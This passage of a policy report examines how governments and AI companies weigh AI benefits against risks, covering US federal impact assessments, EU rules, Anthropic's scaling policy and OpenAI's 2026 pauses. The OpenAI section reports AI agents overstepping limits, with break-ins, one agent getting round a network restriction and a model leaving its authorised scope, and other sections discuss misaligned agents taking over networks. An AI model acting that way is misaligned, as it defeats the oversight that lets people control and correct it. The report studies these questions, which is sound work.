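The long contract does badly in Open Frontier because fraudsters with their own AI soon learn to evade a tool that the department cannot replace. In Take-Off, the tool becomes unsafe and nobody is left to do its work. In Transformation Economy, the long contract's fixed price protects the department when foreign suppliers raise their prices. To prefer the long contract, officials would have to be confident that the future will resemble one of the two scenarios in which it does better. The short contract is worse by £2 million or £3 million a year in those two scenarios, but it avoids much larger losses in two of the others.

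This method goes wrong when the future resembles none of the scenarios, or when officials write the figures to suit a choice they have already made. Having an opponent of the contract fill in one copy of the table would help.

### Gains after the accidents

Brian Jackson is interested in futures between abundance and extinction, where AI brings large benefits but also causes frequent accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part spreads before anyone understands it. Companies are adding AI agents to many such systems. In a Deloitte survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

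He compares national AI strategy to a sprint to build advanced AI first, followed by a marathon to accumulate the largest gains after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. His four scenarios range from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In the middle two, a country that starts later but has 5 per cent lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader.

Jackson's illustration is notional, and the result depends on how close the costs are to the benefits. Suppose each country gains 100 a year from AI before accidents, and the more resilient one starts three years late:

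| Leader's accident costs | Leader's net gain | Resilient country's net gain | When it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 243 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it starts |

If accidents cost only a fifth of the benefits, a slightly more careful rival poses little threat to the leader. Jackson considers the costs of incidents so far relatively modest, which suggests the world is now nearer the top of the table than the bottom. The calculations also leave out any harm the leader's accidents do to the late starter, although he expects accidents to spread across borders in the worse scenarios.

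Resilience is still attractive when nobody knows which row applies, because it has some benefit in all of them. One way to get it is to keep unpredictable AI out of tightly coupled systems, or to leave enough slack for people to notice a fault and stop it. But Jackson acknowledges that some of AI's most valuable uses depend on acting faster than people can. A bank that slowed its trading agent enough for staff to check each trade would lose much of the benefit of using it.

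### Whether to slow development

The dispute over the value of waiting sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier". Castro replied four days later, both to Amodei and to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Castro finds no empirical basis for that estimate.

Castro takes the dangers seriously and wants governments and companies to test for dangerous capabilities, improve containment and monitoring, strengthen cybersecurity, and study how to make AI reliable and understandable. He argues that none of this requires slowing AI development, and that slowing it could make this work harder. A more capable model can find more security holes for engineers to fix and give researchers better tools for examining other models. It may also be better at following instructions.

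Advocates of pacing reply that researchers need time to use what they learn. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk, though he does not propose to stop training models. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents could take over networks of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

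Amodei was more specific in a second essay in November. Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It had also begun to bar each new frontier model from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

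The exception for safety work answers much of Castro's objection. During the wait, researchers could use the new model to look for security holes and examine other models, but not to help develop the next generation. Castro's argument is stronger against a general pause, which would deny researchers the new model entirely.

Break-even analysis can make the rest of the disagreement more precise. If a 90-day wait postpones gains worth $100 billion a year, it costs about $25 billion. To justify that cost by reducing the risk of a $500 billion accident, the wait must lower the accident's probability by at least five percentage points. Castro would presumably doubt that three months of study could do that, and Amodei has not published an estimate. Anthropic could provide some evidence by reporting which faults it found during its six-week delay and whether it would have found them without the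 delay.

Competition makes the required fall harder to achieve. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of models by the full 90 days, and Chinese companies did not wait, two generations would use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that President Trump opposes such guardrails and has made beating China a priority.

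Other critics attack the plan from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote in Freedom Bunker that the plan lacks any check on the officials who would control the speed limit. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the plan is too weak. He complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good choices can make the risks very small.

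Ninety days of testing resembles the tests that catch 5 per cent of unsafe systems if Mowshowitz is right, and those that catch 80 per cent if Amodei is right. In the first case, the choice is between going ahead and not building the system. A government could find out more by planting known faults in a model, as researchers already plant cues to test a model's written reasoning. It could then measure how many faults an evaluation team finds in 30, 60 and 90 days. If the team finds no more after 90 days than after 30, the longer wait is hard to justify.

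## Recording and checking the judgement in governments and AI companies

An assessment affects a decision only if someone writes it down, someone with authority has to act on it, and someone else can check it afterwards. Governments and AI companies now have written procedures for this. The procedures differ in whether benefits and failures appear in the same document, who decides, and what happens if the failures outweigh the benefits.

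### What American agencies must write down

In April 2025 the OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which contains the White House rules for AI in federal agencies. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Officials must presume that software for detecting fraud against government services is high-impact, so a federal agency that bought the fraud tool would normally have to follow the strictest rules.

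The agency would have to test the tool and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the expected benefit over the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and savings, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer who took no part in developing the tool then looks for gaps, and the official who accepts the risk signs the document. The document therefore records benefits and failures together and measures them against a baseline, which many business cases do not do.

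The rules are weaker on what an agency must do with its assessment. An agency must stop using a high-impact tool if it has not followed the required practices, but the rules do not require it to reject a tool when its own assessment shows more harm than benefit. The reviewer works for the same agency, and the signing official must receive the reviewer's comments but can overrule them. The agency may also describe the benefit in words instead of measuring it.

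The OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Michigan's MIDAS and Australia's Robodebt both followed such rules. A federal agency could probably introduce a similar system without completing an AI impact assessment, although those two systems did more documented harm than most machine learning systems have.

### Waivers and changes of label

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, tell the OMB within 30 days and renew the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. These conditions are sensible, but the same officer is responsible for promoting the use of AI.

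FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a provision added in October lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the bans on particular uses. A risk limit is supposed to hold whatever the benefits, so a ban that one official can waive is a weak limit.

An agency can avoid most of the requirements without a waiver if it decides that a tool is not high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, compared with 59 per cent at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The health department may have classified its tools correctly, but it did not answer the reporters' questions about how it classified them.

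The dispute is often about what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision. The OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening job applicants. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026). Both positions can be right if a manager reads every application. If a program ranks 500 applicants and the manager reads only the top 20, the program has in effect rejected the other 480.

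Some agencies have changed labels without explaining why. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes, for example, how Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and erased the risk information it had previously filled in. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa database, saying that officers use it only as an advanced search function. Outsiders can dispute that explanation, but they have nothing to examine for the identity tool. Agencies should have to keep the old entries when they change a label.

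### What auditors found

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place or stop using the tools. The deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs completed the entries for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to development. A few agencies appear to have missed the deadline, and NASA claimed that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails although the independent review was unfinished.

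In September 2026, the inspector general who audits the tax agency, the IRS, published a closer look at five high-impact tools that help the agency select cases to work on. Four of the five had no documents showing that their data quality had been tested, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Staff told the auditors that they had done the checks. Two of the tools had no impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated the current rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The tools take their data from a warehouse whose internal web page advises staff not to rely on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

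Five tools are too few to judge the whole agency, and missing records do not prove that the tests did not happen. But an unrecorded test is of little use to anyone else. If the tools start to select the wrong taxpayers next year, staff will not be able to compare the new data with the data they originally checked. The IRS agreed to complete the impact assessments by November 2026, but unless an official had waived the requirement, it should have stopped using the two unassessed tools in April.

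Even when officials write down a risk, they may rate it too low. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared its ratings of 53 federal technology investments with those of the officials in charge. FedScoop's *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* reports that 27 of the ratings matched and that the GAO found more risk in 24, so it could have found less in at most two. If officials were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of the GAO finding more risk in at least 24 of 26 disagreements would be about 1 in 190,000.

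The investments were in information technology generally, not specifically AI. The GAO blamed slow updates and rating processes that took too long, and did not accuse anyone of bias. Those causes are relevant to AI too, because an old rating may describe a model the agency no longer uses.

The Department of Agriculture shows another way an assessment can quickly go out of date. Its inspector general found that the department had missed the April deadline and that 73 of its 82 AI uses lacked the required security authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. The auditors could not confirm that the list of AI tools was complete because the department had relied on its offices to report their own. In October, one of its technology officials said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to Will (2026), *Keeping a human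 in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

In the fraud example, human review turned a loss of £31.5 million into a gain of £5.2 million in an ordinary year. An agency that dismissed the reviewers would still have a signed assessment showing the gain. A large cut in staff should therefore trigger a new assessment, just as a new version of the software would.

### European duties concentrate on harm

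Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk AI systems. Any organisation that uses such a system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also do one. A benefits agency would probably need an assessment before using an AI tool to detect fraud.

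The agency would describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect, and how it could harm them. It would also say who will oversee the tool and what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then notify the national regulator. The agency would not have to estimate the money recovered or any other benefit. European data protection law partly fills this gap by requiring a separate assessment for risky uses of personal data, which must consider whether the use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

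Leaving benefits out of the assessment means that a large saving for the agency cannot conceal a violation of somebody's rights. But officials then cannot use the assessment to choose between a tool that wrongly accuses 2,000 people and investigators who wrongly accuse 1,000 but miss far more fraud. Article 27 also does not oblige the agency to abandon the tool if the expected harm is serious. Lawmakers have postponed the duty to carry out the assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for this class of high-risk system.

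The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers developers of the most capable models. A company that signs it must set criteria in advance for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, including risk tiers based on what a model can do and a safety margin for errors in the tests. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

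The company must also send the EU's AI Office its reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The conditions are especially useful because reviewers can use them to decide what to watch for after the release. The main weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for proceeding, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while both following the code. Signing the code is also voluntary, although the legal duties it helps companies meet are binding.

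### Anthropic's weighing of benefits and risks

Of the company policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares benefits and risks most explicitly. The policy, which took effect in July, covers catastrophic risks, and its stated aim is for the benefits of the company's models to "exceed their costs" for the world at large.

Anthropic makes this judgement in risk reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Staff list how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, present the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, describe the safeguards, and estimate the risk that remains. They then have to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and decide what to release or develop.

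The policy covers risks in detail but gives little guidance on measuring benefits. It doesn't specify a unit, a baseline or a period, so a few general sentences about medicine and science might satisfy it. Anthropic could publish a break-even value even if it thinks any total would be guesswork. If a report put the chance of a $1 trillion accident at 0.1 per cent a year, the benefits would have to be worth at least $1 billion a year, and readers could judge whether that was plausible.

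In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic made a firmer promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. The thresholds meant to trigger stricter safeguards proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. In the policy, the company also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued,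 the least careful ones would set the pace.

Critics objected to the change. Semafor's February headline was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics can also point out that Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If those companies were following Anthropic's example, they may also follow it in dropping the promise.

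### When a rival's conduct changes the decision

The policy now has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, which roughly means those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

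None of these commitments requires a delay if a careless rival is close behind, which may be when the danger is greatest. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Because a delay requires clear or strong evidence about competitors, the company is usually free to continue when it is uncertain.

Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances. In the summer of 2026 it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it announced the six-week delay to its next model. So Transformer's headline was wrong as a forecast, but a company can cancel a voluntary pause more easily than it can break a public promise.

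The policy also allows Anthropic to justify a model partly by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from other companies' models. This is legitimate if the benefits are marginal too. Suppose other companies' models would bring the world $1 trillion a year and a 5 per cent annual chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. One more company raises the benefits by $20 billion a year and the chance to 5.2 per cent. The extra risk has an expected cost of $20 billion a year, which cancels the extra benefits. If the company's customers received $200 billion of benefits a year but could have got most of them from rivals, counting the full $200 billion would make the same decision appear to have a net benefit of $180 billion a year.

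When Anthropic relies on this argument and the risk from the whole industry is high, it requires its report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report. The requirement to discuss benefits does not explicitly exclude those that rivals would have provided, so a reviewer should check whether the report counts them.

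### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI stopped or restricted its work several times in 2026, mostly in response to its agents' break-ins and other breaches of their limits.

| Decision | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | Training of its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra's cyber abilities |
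| Early September | GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions, which only a small group of testers can use | The model reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk |
| Late September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got round a network restriction |
| Late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

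The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would end the September pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Restricting the cyber functions is the easiest of these decisions to defend. Most customers want Astra for other work, so OpenAI kept most of the benefit while reducing a particular danger. The restriction resembles the housing agency's decision to have a second person approve large payments. It still depends on the safeguards working, because the version most people use has the same abilities.

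Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra caused a greater loss, but customers still had GPT-6 Astra. A break-even calculation should therefore count only the improvement between the two models as the loss from the delay.

OpenAI has not published such a calculation for any of the four decisions. Outsiders can see that it gave up something valuable, but they cannot tell how low the risk would have had to be for it to continue. Two of the decisions followed incidents, so they provide little evidence about whether the company would stop before one. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because it followed a test.

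The pauses also weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop, since OpenAI stopped while its rivals were free to carry on. But a pause of a few weeks harms a company much less than one long enough to erase its lead. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds, also made an exception for competitors. OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it had to acknowledge publicly that it had done so.

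### When the beneficiary does the weighing

In all these arrangements, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system also judges whether it should.

| | Benefits and failures together? | Who decides | If the failures weigh more |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency with high-impact AI | Yes | An agency official | The official can still accept the risk |
| EU public body with high-risk AI | No, only harms | The body itself | It must plan for the harm but need not stop |
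| Signatory of the EU code | No, only risks | The developer | It may not proceed while it finds the risk unacceptable |
| Anthropic | Yes, with no set method | Two executives, sometimes with the board and trust | They decide, subject to the commitments on competitors |
| OpenAI | No published comparison | The company | It paused, restricted or shelved models in 2026 |

A preference for one answer can distort an assessment without anyone lying, and can even decide whether it finds a gain or a loss. At its original setting, the fraud tool gained an average of £0.225 million a year when a wrongful accusation cost £1,000 and a recession came one year in five. An official whose promotion depends on the tool might choose £900 and one year in six, which would raise the average gain to £2.4 million. A sceptical colleague who chose £1,100 and one year in four would find an average loss of £2.5 million.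 Each could defend both of the numbers they chose.

The people inside an organisation also know the most about the system, so excluding them would make the assessment worse. It is better for them to write it and for someone who gains nothing from the decision to choose the disputed inputs, or at least recalculate the result with different ones. The opposite bias needs the same attention, because a reviewer who will be blamed for an accident, but never for a benefit that people did not receive, has a reason to be too cautious.

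### Outside reviewers, audit laws and the White House accord

Under Anthropic's rules, an organisation that reviews its risk reports cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewers see a nearly complete report, and their published findings can criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

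A full outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet require one, although it was running pilots.

A review, when there is one, may come too late to influence the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board considers the report. Anthropic also looks for reviewers who are experts on dangerous capabilities, but a risk-benefit judgement also needs someone who can check whether the claimed benefits are real, and these experts may have no particular skill in that.

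In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators can see tests as they happen instead of relying on a finished report. But evaluators who work beside the staff every day may come to share their view, so they need a right to publish and an employer who can replace them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that expects a bad audit could refuse to cooperate and would mainly risk embarrassment.

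Illinois has an audit law, and a company cannot withdraw from a legal duty when the results become inconvenient. The value of such a law depends on what the auditor must examine. Anthropic already plans to commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. If a company's procedures let the chief executive accept any risk, it could pass such a review after accepting a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

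Who pays the reviewer also matters. Anthropic gives the example that a reviewer's revenue should not depend "entirely" on AI companies, but a firm that got 80 per cent of its income from them would still have a strong reason to soften its criticism. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditor itself. Similarly, the IRS does not choose the inspector general who audits it or decide what the inspector general may publish.

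Auditors do not need to check every assessment. If a quarter of an agency's assessments have serious gaps, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The agency must not choose the ten, and the auditor needs a complete list of assessments to choose from. The Department of Agriculture could not guarantee such a list.

### What a reviewer should find in a written assessment

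1. The options compared, the period covered and the people counted, with the same baseline for benefits and harms.
2. The source of each benefit figure, whether anyone has measured it, and the date on which a named person will compare it with the result. Few governments do this now.
3. A probability and a cost for error, distribution shift, opacity and loss of control, given as ranges where necessary, or a reason for leaving one out.
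4. Test records that another person could use to repeat the work, including the version of the system, the data and the unfavourable results.
5. The number of staff who will check the output, the time they will have for each case, and the share of mistakes they caught in a trial.
6. The rule used to weigh the outcomes and any risk limit, with evidence that officials chose both before they saw the results.
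7. The break-even value of each input that could reverse the decision.
8. The names of the people who wrote the assessment and accepted the risk, what they stand to gain, and any objections in the objectors' own words.
9. Every waiver, exemption and change of risk label, with the reasons and the earlier entry.
10. The events that would make the assessment invalid, the person who can stop the system, and what will do its work if that person does.
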